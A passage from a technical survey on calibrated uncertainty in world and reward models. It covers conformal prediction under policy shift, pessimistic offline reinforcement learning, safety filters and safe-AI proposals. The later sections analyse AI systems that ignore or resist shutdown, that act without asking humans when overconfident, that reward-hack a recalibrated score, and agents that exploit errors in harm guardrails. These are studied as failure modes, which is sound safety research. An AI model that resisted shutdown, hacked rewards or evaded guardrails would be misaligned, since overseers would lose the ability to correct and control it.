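*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) makes the correction depend on features of the whole forecast, so it can stretch wide forecasts more than narrow ones. This would not help the gripper, because its forecasts are equally wide in free motion and in contact. The correction would also have to use the input, as it does in Park and colleagues' fine-tuned process reward models.

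### A guarantee from 99 errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, guarantees coverage without assuming that the model is accurate. The split version needs only a trained model and some held-out cases.

Suppose we know the errors of 99 held-out predictions of a gripper's position, but not the error of the next prediction. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors. An interval that extends by that known error on either side of the new prediction therefore has a 90% probability of containing the true position.

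*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general rule. For $n$ held-out errors and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the interval uses the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight errors and a 90% target, $k$ would be 9. There is no ninth error, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

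A bad model gets wide intervals. To make the width vary between predictions, engineers can divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate and rank the resulting ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3.1, each interval extends 3.1 times the uncertainty estimate to either side of the prediction. Coverage is still 90% if the uncertainty estimates are nonsense, but the widths then don't show which predictions are less reliable.

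The 90% is an average over cases, so it may not hold in every region. It is also an average over calibration sets. With any one set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

Researchers have applied the method to reward models. Park and colleagues use it to set lower bounds on a process reward model's success rates. Pan and colleagues hold out 20% of their training data and choose how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must include to contain 90% of the held-out ratings. They prove that coverage approaches 90% for individual answers, not just on average. But the proof assumes that the network's quantiles converge to the true ones, in which case the intervals would hardly need calibrating. Their reported tests measure accuracy, so they do not show whether 90% of ratings fall inside the intervals.

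### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different policy. Suppose the old policy makes 90 slow movements and 10 fast ones, and the model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 cm for slow movements and between 0 and 4 cm for fast ones. For 90% coverage, split conformal prediction gives a limit of about 0.97 cm. If a new policy moves fast half of the time, only 61% of errors fall within that limit, although neither the model nor the robot has changed.

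Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out error. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability of a case under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, slow movements get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and fast ones get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The share of held-out case $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

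where $x$ is the new case. The new case's own share counts as an infinitely large error, because nobody knows that error yet. The limit is the smallest error at which the shares add up to 90%. Here it is the ninth smallest of the ten fast errors, or about 3.3 cm, and coverage returns to about 90%.

However, the limit now depends on just ten measurements. Statisticians summarise this loss as an effective sample size:

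$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 100 movements have an effective sample size of 36.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by drawing test cases that favoured some wing shapes and sound frequencies, and repeated the test over 5,000 random splits of the data. At a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% without the shift, 82.2% with it, and 90.8% after weighting. Weighting reduced the effective sample size, so coverage varied more between splits than it had without the shift.

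The weighted guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to raise the target level so that coverage is likely to hold for the one set a user has. Rare cases with large weights increase the amount of calibration data this requires. In one of the paper's examples, nearly all the weights are close to 1 but a few are about 21, and simple bounds would in effect make the calibration set 21 times smaller.

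### A test on robot recordings

In October 2026, Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, applied this method to world models. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the weight is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The first factor compares how often the policies visit the state, and the second compares how likely they are to take the action there. If a new policy reaches a state twice as often and is three times as likely to take a given action there, the weight is 6.

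When the ratio is unknown, a classifier can estimate it by learning to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. If the classifier trains on equal amounts of data from each policy and gives a case a probability $h$ of coming from the new policy, the estimated weight is $h/(1-h)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

Estimated weights are the exact weights for some distribution $\hat Q$, which may differ from the new policy's true distribution $Q$. Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ holds under $\hat Q$. Switching to $Q$ can lower the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between the two, so

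$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{TV}(Q, \hat Q)$$

To test this, Mittal and Gupta used a released world model that predicts features of the next camera image, and 192 recorded transitions from a robot arm picking, pushing and folding. They ranked the transitions by the size of the arm's movement, which had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the model's error. The "old policy" favoured small movements and the "new policy" favoured large ones. For each strength of shift, they drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives coverage at a 90% target.

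| Distance between old and new policy | No weights | Learned weights | Learned weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size (uncapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, coverage without weights fell to 55.0%, and the learned weights restored it to 90.9%. The distance between $\hat Q$ and $Q$ was 0.9%, so the bound guaranteed coverage of at least 89.1%. Capping the weights, a common way to stop a few cases from dominating, raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125. But it increased the distance to 18.7%, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

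The classifier's task was unusually easy because its only input was the movement ranking that the researchers had used to construct the shift, and its formula had the correct form. With a real change of policy, it would have to learn which differences in camera images and actions matter.

The calibration and test cases also came from the same pool of 192 transitions, so many of the test errors were already in the calibration set. The experiment shows that the weighting works on this pool, but provides little evidence about new recordings. Even the effective sample size of 73 overstates the amount of independent data, because it counts repeated draws of the same transitions, which came from only 15 recordings.

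Estimating the first factor of the weight normally requires states that the new policy has visited. This removes much of the method's benefit for a world model, because running the policy also shows what happened next, and engineers could calibrate directly on those outcomes. The method is more useful for reward models, where answers are easy to generate but human judgements are expensive.

### Where the weights run out

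No weight can correct for cases the old policy never visited. If it never made a fast movement, the data contain no errors from fast movements to give more weight to. The weights also assume that the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of outcomes as before. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, a car could visit the same positions and take the same actions as before, so every weight would be 1 even though the predictions were wrong.

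Long rollouts need a weight for the whole sequence of actions, which is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) builds intervals for the total future reward of a policy. In its theorem, the coverage error depends on the errors in the weights and in the learned model of future reward. Using more steps of observed reward reduces the dependence on that model.

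Coverage averaged over the new policy's actions may also be less relevant than coverage for the action it selects. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calibrates only on records where the old policy took the action that the new one would choose. It weights each record by the inverse of the old policy's probability of taking that action. If this probability was 10%, only about one record in ten is usable.

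For a language model, the weights can in principle be computed exactly, because the prompts stay the same and both policies assign a computable probability to any answer. But the effective sample shrinks quickly. If the new policy picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from the old policy, an answer that scores higher than a share $u$ of the old policy's answers has a weight of $n u^{n-1}$, and the effective sample is a fraction $(2n-1)/n^2$ of the original. With 10,000 labelled answers, the effective sample is about 1,200 for $n = 16$ and about 20 for $n = 1{,}000$.

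Exact weights at least give a warning, because the interval becomes infinitely wide when the calibration data contain too little evidence about a new answer. In the earlier example of overoptimisation, training raised the share of one overrated kind of answer from one in a million to 77%. Such an answer has a weight of about 770,000, while 10,000 calibration answers of other kinds have a combined weight of about 2,300. The new answer's share of the total weight exceeds 10%, so its interval is infinitely wide. Capping the weights at 5 would produce a finite interval that the calibration data don't support.

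### Using held-out error to choose a model

If a world model's errors are too large to correct, engineers can use held-out data to choose a different model. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) did this in *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation* for simulated robots whose physics had changed. In one task, half of the motors of a four-legged "ant" stopped working. The researchers held out 10% of 10,000 transitions from the changed robot and used the rest to fit a correction to a model of the original robot and to train a new model from scratch. They then deployed the candidate with the lower error on the held-out transitions.

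The "calibration risk" in the title is this prediction error, scaled by how much each quantity normally varies. It doesn't use the models' uncertainty estimates, so it measures accuracy rather than calibration.

In all ten runs for each robot, the method chose the new model for the ant and for a half-cheetah with altered gravity, and the corrected model for a walker with altered friction. For the ant, the choice raised the total reward by 1,530 compared with the rejected model, with a 95% interval from 427 to 2,833. For the other two robots, the interval included zero. The simpler strategy of always training a new model did not give clearly different rewards on any of the three.

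The method chooses a model using only transitions from random actions, and it never revisits that choice. A model that is better under random actions could be worse for a trained policy. The method does retrain the chosen model every 1,000 steps on the policy's latest experience, so the model can adapt.

### When the policy trains against the calibrated score

The conformal guarantees require weights that do not depend on the calibration data. Training a policy against a recalibrated reward violates this requirement, because the calibration data affect the reward, the reward affects the policy, and the policy determines the new cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this loop to adaptive data analysis, in which researchers choose their next question after seeing the data, invalidating the usual statistical tests.

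Recalibrating after each round may not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. Suppose 90% of answers with a reward of 0.9 were correct until the policy learned a trick that earns 0.9 for wrong answers. New labels show that only 60% of answers with this score are now correct. Temperature scaling, or any other correction based on the score alone, lowers the reward equally for the correct answers and the wrong ones, so the policy has no reason to give up the trick.

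*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studied a related problem in clinical note writing and in a task designed to provoke sycophancy. Recalibrating the reward with expert labels on the current model's answers did not stop reward hacking, but labels on answers from a different distribution, which the paper calls an envelope, reduced it. This is probably because the current model rarely writes the answers that training will later favour, so labels on its answers provide little information about those favoured answers.

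Evidence also suggests that calibration can hold as the policy changes, even without a guarantee. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the reward model's expected calibration error on the changing policy's own answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same language model. Neither was calibrated on that policy's answers. The ordinary judge mainly erred by scoring correct answers too low, which slows learning but does not reward the policy for tricking the judge.

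A more cautious option is to limit how far the policy may move. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that the shift is known, because the agent's designers cause it themselves. They can therefore use data from a policy they already trust to work out, before deployment, which settings of the new policy would keep its risk below a chosen limit.

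## Does acting cautiously where a model is uncertain reduce harm?

Many planners penalise or avoid actions whose outcomes the world model is uncertain about. If the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the model's error, this caution provably limits how far the policy's true return can fall below its predicted return. In experiments, caution has sharply reduced failures when the system was also given information about what counts as a failure. When a planner used uncertainty as its only signal of danger, collisions did not fall and may have risen.

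### Why a penalty gives a lower bound

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from fixed recordings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (*MOPO*, 2020) asked how far the policy's true return can fall below the return the model predicts. The return is the sum of rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

A policy can be followed in the model for some number of steps and in the real world after that. Switching to the real world one step later replaces one real transition with a predicted one. If $V(s')$ is the true return from state $s'$ onwards, the effect on the total return depends only on the difference in average $V(s')$ between the predicted and the real next state. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the whole gap between predicted and true return.

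If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The difference at each step is therefore at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the predicted and the real distribution of the next state. Now assume that $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than that distance. The true return is then at least the return that the policy earns inside the model with the reward

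$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Training on $\tilde r$ therefore maximises a lower bound on the true return. For example, one plan might have a predicted return of 10 and a total penalty of 1, and another a predicted return of 14 and a total penalty of 8. Their true returns are at least 9 and 6, so the first plan has the higher penalised return. If $u$ is four times too small, the penalties shrink to 0.25 and 2. The second plan then has the higher penalised return, 12 against 9.75, although its true return may be only 6.

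The proof assumes that $u$ bounds the error at every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a $u$ admissible but do not show how to obtain one. Their software sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. They chose $\lambda$ by trying a few values, mostly 1 and 5, and keeping the one with the best final performance.

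A penalty that satisfied the proof would often be too large to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the formula gives $\lambda = 99$, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted distribution leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost the highest reward for that step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a provably correct penalty would have to be about as large as the highest possible return.

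The practical version still helped when the task required behavior that was not in the recorded data. In one test, a policy had to make a simulated cheetah jump using recordings of it running. The average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, though the results without it varied enormously between runs. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement gave 3,577, and one based on the model's true error gave 3,819. On one set of recordings for the running task itself, the penalty made almost no difference (6,406 against 6,409).

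### Halting instead of paying

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a halt state. The method labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the truth. From any other pair, the rollout moves to the halt state and stays there, receiving a large negative reward at every step. Under MOPO's penalty, a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which the halt state prevents.

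Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return inside this pessimistic model can exceed the true return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

plus a term for errors about the starting state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows a gap of 198, almost the entire range. To bring the gap down to 1, $\alpha$ has to be about 0.00005.

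No one can guarantee such accuracy for a neural network, so the software trains four networks and treats a prediction as known if the largest gap between any two of them is below a tuned threshold. The proof no longer applies, because all four networks can make the same mistake. Penalising the reward and halting rollouts both remain in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the penalised reward as the generic form, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in a way equivalent to MOReL's halt.

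A recent paper states the assumption openly. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study an agent whose surroundings may work against it, such as a car merging into a lane where other drivers react. They prove that total violations of a safety constraint grow more slowly than the number of episodes. For this, they write, "we need our model to be calibrated", by which they mean

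$$|f(s,a,\bar a) - \mu(s,a,\bar a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a,\bar a)$$

where $f$ is the true next state before noise, $\mu$ the prediction, $\sigma$ the stated uncertainty, $\beta$ a multiplier, and $\bar a$ the adversary's action. With high probability, this must hold for all states and actions at once.

Requiring every prediction to stay within its error bound is much stricter than requiring calibration in the usual sense. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of staying within its bound, the chance that 100 in a row do so is 0.6%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest recalibrating neural networks, but recalibration can still leave a few large errors, which a planner tends to find.

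### A robot that learned to race

The best-known real-world success is the Mini Wheelbot, a one-wheeled robot that learned to race in 11 minutes of real driving. *Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) trained the robot's policy on rollouts from Infoprop, which ends a rollout once the model becomes too uncertain. A person first drove the robot around the track for a minute to provide data. The policy completed its first lap after six minutes of experience. By the end, it averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the conventional controller, and had learned to make controlled slides through fast corners.

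This shows that a policy can learn quickly from a model that is used only where its uncertainty is low. It is weak evidence about the effect of that restriction, because Subhasish and colleagues describe a single run and did not repeat it without the uncertainty limit. The conventional controller was also not designed for racing. The experiment measured speed rather than harm. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) reports that the robot can stand up by itself from any position, so a fall matters little here.

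### Avoiding failure and uncertainty together

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) counted failures in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter alongside the policy. The filter sets a boundary between allowed and disallowed actions and replaces any disallowed action with the nearest allowed one. Engineers provide some initial data and specify which states count as failures, such as a fall. The filter must avoid those states and any state-action pair where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

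The filter learns entirely inside the world model. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. The first step that is not earns $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and ends the rollout. If that happens after $T$ steps, the total is

$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this total ranges from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for no failure. An expected total of 0 implies that the filter will prevent failure for at least 69 steps on average. This result holds only inside the model, and applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever its uncertainty is low.

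As the filtered policy gathers data, the region of low uncertainty grows and the filter becomes less restrictive. In simulations of a pole-balancing cart and a two-legged walker, with ten runs each, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with three other methods. No run on the cart had more than one failure.

One of the three, Infoprop combined with ordinary policy training, limits the use of uncertain predictions but has no safety filter. It earned higher rewards than Dyna-SAuR but failed at least 100 times as often, so uncertainty limits alone did not keep the robot safe. Caution also held back learning on the walker, where performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the region where the model is certain grows too slowly when a state has many dimensions.

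None of the three ablations in the main comparison removed the uncertainty limit, so the results do not show how many failures the limit itself prevented. Seo and colleagues did test their block-pulling task with and without the limit, and adding it prevented a third of the remaining failures.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that such caution reduces harm. Its filter, UPSi, computes a region meant to contain every possible outcome of a plan, and requires the whole region to satisfy the safety constraints and lie where the model is certain. A simplified version failed much less often than earlier neural-network filters that ignored epistemic uncertainty.

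UPSi measures certainty by Infoprop's ratio $g = v/(v+d)$, where $v$ is the noise and $d$ is the disagreement between networks, averaged over the quantities in the state. The ratio stays the same if noise and disagreement both become five times as large, so a noisy process can count as certain even if the networks disagree much more than they do about a less noisy one. The region of possible outcomes includes noise but not disagreement, so the proof must assume that the model's bias is negligible wherever the ratio is high.

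### A penalty that did not prevent collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, July 2026) reported the opposite result. A simulated robot has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses them with lidar, which measures distances in 32 directions. At each step, the planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions and predicts where each would take the robot. It picks the sequence with the lowest sum of the remaining distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort, and $\lambda$ times a risk signal.

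Wang compared four risk signals: ensemble disagreement, the output of a small network trained on collision labels, the predicted time until an obstacle comes too close, and the smallest lidar distance along the path. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Smallest lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
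| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The rise from 26% to 34%, or from 52 collisions to 68, could be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of episodes as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from −1 to +17 percentage points. Wang used the same 200 starting positions and obstacle layouts for both, so a paired test could be more precise, but the reported test compares disagreement with the collision predictor. The data still make it unlikely that the disagreement penalty greatly reduced collisions.

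Wang attributes the failure to a correlation of only 0.11 between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle, measured over about 50,000 states. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The weak correlation explains why the penalty did not help, but not why it would do harm. Wang suggests that the penalty pushed the robot out of open areas, where disagreement was high, and into predictable but narrow corridors.

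The experiment used one simulated task and an ensemble of three networks. Disagreement among only three networks is a noisy estimate of uncertainty, and that noise alone would lower the correlation. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and harm begins at a sharp boundary, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better in other settings. Wang also used a pendulum-balancing task, but only to test whether more accurate models plan better, so it provides no evidence about the penalty.

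The alternatives also had advantages over the disagreement penalty. The planner computed the lidar signal from the obstacles' current positions, which appeared nowhere else in its cost. The 1% result therefore mainly shows that a planner avoids obstacles better when it uses their positions. The collision predictor is harder to interpret. Its listed inputs are the robot's position, heading and speeds and the proposed action, but the obstacles are in new places in every episode. Wang does not explain how a network with these inputs could get 97% of harmful–harmless pairs right. The 26% collision rate without a penalty also matches none of the four world models in the study's main comparison, whose collision rates range from 12% to 38%.

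### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

These results are consistent because uncertainty about the next state differs from the probability of harm. A model can predict with certainty that a robot is about to hit a wall, and can be very uncertain about where the robot will stop in an empty hall, where any stopping point is safe.

Suppose a planner chooses among three paths past a wall, and the errors in its predictions follow a bell curve with the stated standard deviation.

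| Path | Predicted distance from wall | Standard deviation | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 cm | 10 cm | 0.00003% |
| B | 2 cm | 1 cm | 2.3% |
| C | 2 cm | 4 cm | 31% |

A penalty on the standard deviation alone favours B over A, although B is far more dangerous. Uncertainty still matters, since it accounts for the whole difference between B and C, but the calculation has to combine it with the distance from the wall. The estimated standard deviation also has to have the right scale. If the true standard deviation on path B is 10 cm instead of 1 cm, the chance of a collision is 42%.

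Dyna-SAuR and UPSi check predicted states against a definition of failure and use uncertainty to determine where that check is reliable. Wang's planner had no such check when ensemble disagreement was its only risk signal. That disagreement measured uncertainty about the robot's own movement, so it gave little information about obstacles.

The lower-bound proof is also consistent with Wang's result. The bound covers only what the reward measures, and the planner's cost function measured progress towards the goal. Even a perfect $u$ would have guaranteed only that the robot got about as close to the goal as predicted. If the cost function had included a large penalty for predicted collisions, the bound would have covered collisions too.

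### Testing the signal before using it

Wang proposes a test for any signal that engineers want to use as a risk penalty. Engineers collect cases in which they know whether harm occurred, then measure how well the signal predicts it, using correlation or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher signal than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Wang rejects signals with a correlation below 0.3 in absolute value or an AUC below 0.65. Disagreement fails, with a correlation of 0.11 and an AUC of 0.60, while the collision predictor has an AUC of 0.97 and the lidar signal 1.00. For signals that pass, Wang recommends using the smallest penalty weight that meets the safety target and continuing to check the AUC during use.

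The test takes little effort and would have revealed the problem in this experiment, but its thresholds need care. Taken literally, the rule on absolute correlation would accept a signal whose correlation with harm is −0.5, and penalising that signal would push the robot towards harm. The correlation threshold is also too strict for rare harms, for which the AUC is the better measure. If 1% of cases are harmful and the signal is one standard deviation higher in those cases, the AUC is 0.76 but the correlation is only 0.10.

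Rare harms also leave few cases to test on. With 20 harmful cases, the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 is about 0.07, too large to tell whether a signal's true AUC is above or below 0.65. Because a penalty changes which states the robot visits, a signal that predicted harm under the old policy may not predict it under the new one.

A signal that fails this test may still help detect where the model's predictions are unreliable. Dyna-SAuR uses uncertainty for this purpose, and a collision predictor cannot replace it there. For that use, engineers should check whether the signal correlates with the model's errors about failure, such as crashes the model failed to predict.

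## What do proposals for safe AI require of these estimates?

Some proposals for safe AI use a system's posterior to decide when it should ask a human, which actions to block, or whether a proof of safety applies. Most need the estimated probability of harm to be correct, or at least not too low, in rare cases that a planner has selected. Pessimistic agents instead need the posterior to keep some weight on harmful possibilities that the data have not ruled out. Average calibration is not enough to meet either requirement.

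### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that is meant to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without permission, ask the human first, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it asks, a rational human allows the action when its value $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when $U$ is negative.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting without permission is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Asking is worth 0.9, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. In general, the gain from asking over the best alternative is

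$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

which is 0.5 here. The gain is never negative, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

Now suppose the robot wrongly puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.999. It values acting at 0.994 and asking at 0.999, so it expects to gain only 0.005 by asking. If the delay from asking reduces the payoff by 0.01, the robot acts without permission and gets 0.4 on average instead of 0.89. It also acts without permission if the human mistakenly blocks 1% of good actions, because it then values asking at only 0.989. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that ignoring a human can be right, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off. But an overconfident robot would also ignore a competent adult.

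A robot can be calibrated on average and still fail this way. Suppose it gives 100,000 actions a 0.999 probability of being good. Of these, 99,000 are routine and harmless, and 1,000 are novel, of which 100 are harmful. The robot is calibrated on average, because 0.1% of all the actions are harmful. But it never asks about the novel ones, even though asking about them is worth 0.9 and acting is worth 0.4. Engineers could look for this failure by having people review actions the robot would have taken without asking, with extra reviews of novel and high-stakes ones, since they would miss it if they reviewed only the cases in which the robot asks.

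### When the error lies outside the uncertainty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system can be uncertain about human values and still ignore a shutdown order. In CIRL, a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. In one game, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives a reward of $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system doesn't know $\theta$ but can learn about it from the human's orders.

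In 10% of games, a programming error flips a sign, so the system calculates the payoff of the risky action as $2 + 52\theta$. The result is either 2 or 54, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In half of these games the true payoff is −50. These losses contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, and no outcome pays more than 2, so the human loses on average with any strategy. Adding an off switch does not help, because the system calculates a higher payoff for continuing than for shutting down. Evidence that $\theta$ is 1 raises the calculated payoff for continuing further.

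Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order raises the average payoff to 0.9. But this works only if the system cannot avoid situations where the human can give that order. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

An accuracy test can miss such errors too. Suppose a system treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It observes the human choose the good one many times and predicts every choice correctly, so it passes the test. When it takes over, it performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the system never shuts down.

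Later work has narrowed the original result further. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves open how this result depends on the robot's prior. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues found that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves, that if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

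*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system a small set of separate utilities instead of relying on uncertainty about preferences. It proves that these utilities guarantee that the system accepts correction in a one-step game with private information. It defines the off switch as working if the system would be off after waiting for the human and receiving an "off" reply. The system still has to predict this correctly, but engineers can test that prediction far more easily than a posterior over everything people value.

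### A bound on harm from plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of harm. If one of these theories is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the correct theory's, even if no one knows which theory that is. A vote among the theories could allow an action that the correct theory would block.

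Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the method sorts them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. The following example for one action is invented.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Weight as a fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
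| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 40% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 2%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it also keeps C and estimates the risk at 40%. The posterior average is 9.6%, so an estimate meant to be cautious can be lower than the average if $\alpha$ is too large.

The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight $P(\tau^*)$. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always among those kept, and the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This holds for every action at every time, including actions a planner selects. If the prior gives the true theory no weight, more data may only make the posterior confident in a wrong theory.

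The guarantee requires extreme caution even in a small problem. One test of the guardrail used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high, killing the agent. The test included 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ would need $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when $\alpha$ was close to 1.

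The experiment also shows how averages can mislead. With large $\alpha$, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but only because of the less dangerous actions. When the true probability of harm was 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

Real systems would also have to approximate the posterior, and finding the right set of theories is harder still. A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and Bengio and colleagues say that how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors is an open problem. Developers could test for this in simulated worlds where they know the true risks. They would train an agent to get harmful actions past the guardrail and count how many of the approved actions were riskier than estimated.

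### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme aims to build such a guardrail from a system that only makes predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a network, the Predictor, that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X", so that it learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them. The training process never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Separate software uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase reaches a threshold.

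The paper states that average calibration is not enough and defines a stricter property called epistemic caution. For a chosen level $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a statement if it gives a probability below $\rho/2$ when the exact posterior is above $\rho$, or makes the mirror-image error near 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, reporting 1% when the posterior is 20% is a failure, but reporting 0.0001% when the posterior is 9% is not. A guardrail against catastrophes would therefore need a much smaller $\rho$.

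Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become vanishingly rare among deployment queries as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those queries and that the distribution of queries does not change as the Predictor trains. An agent that searches for plans the current Predictor underrates would change that distribution. Even if only one plan in a million is a failure, an agent that tries a million independent plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure.

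A second theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It compares Predictors with similar training loss:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

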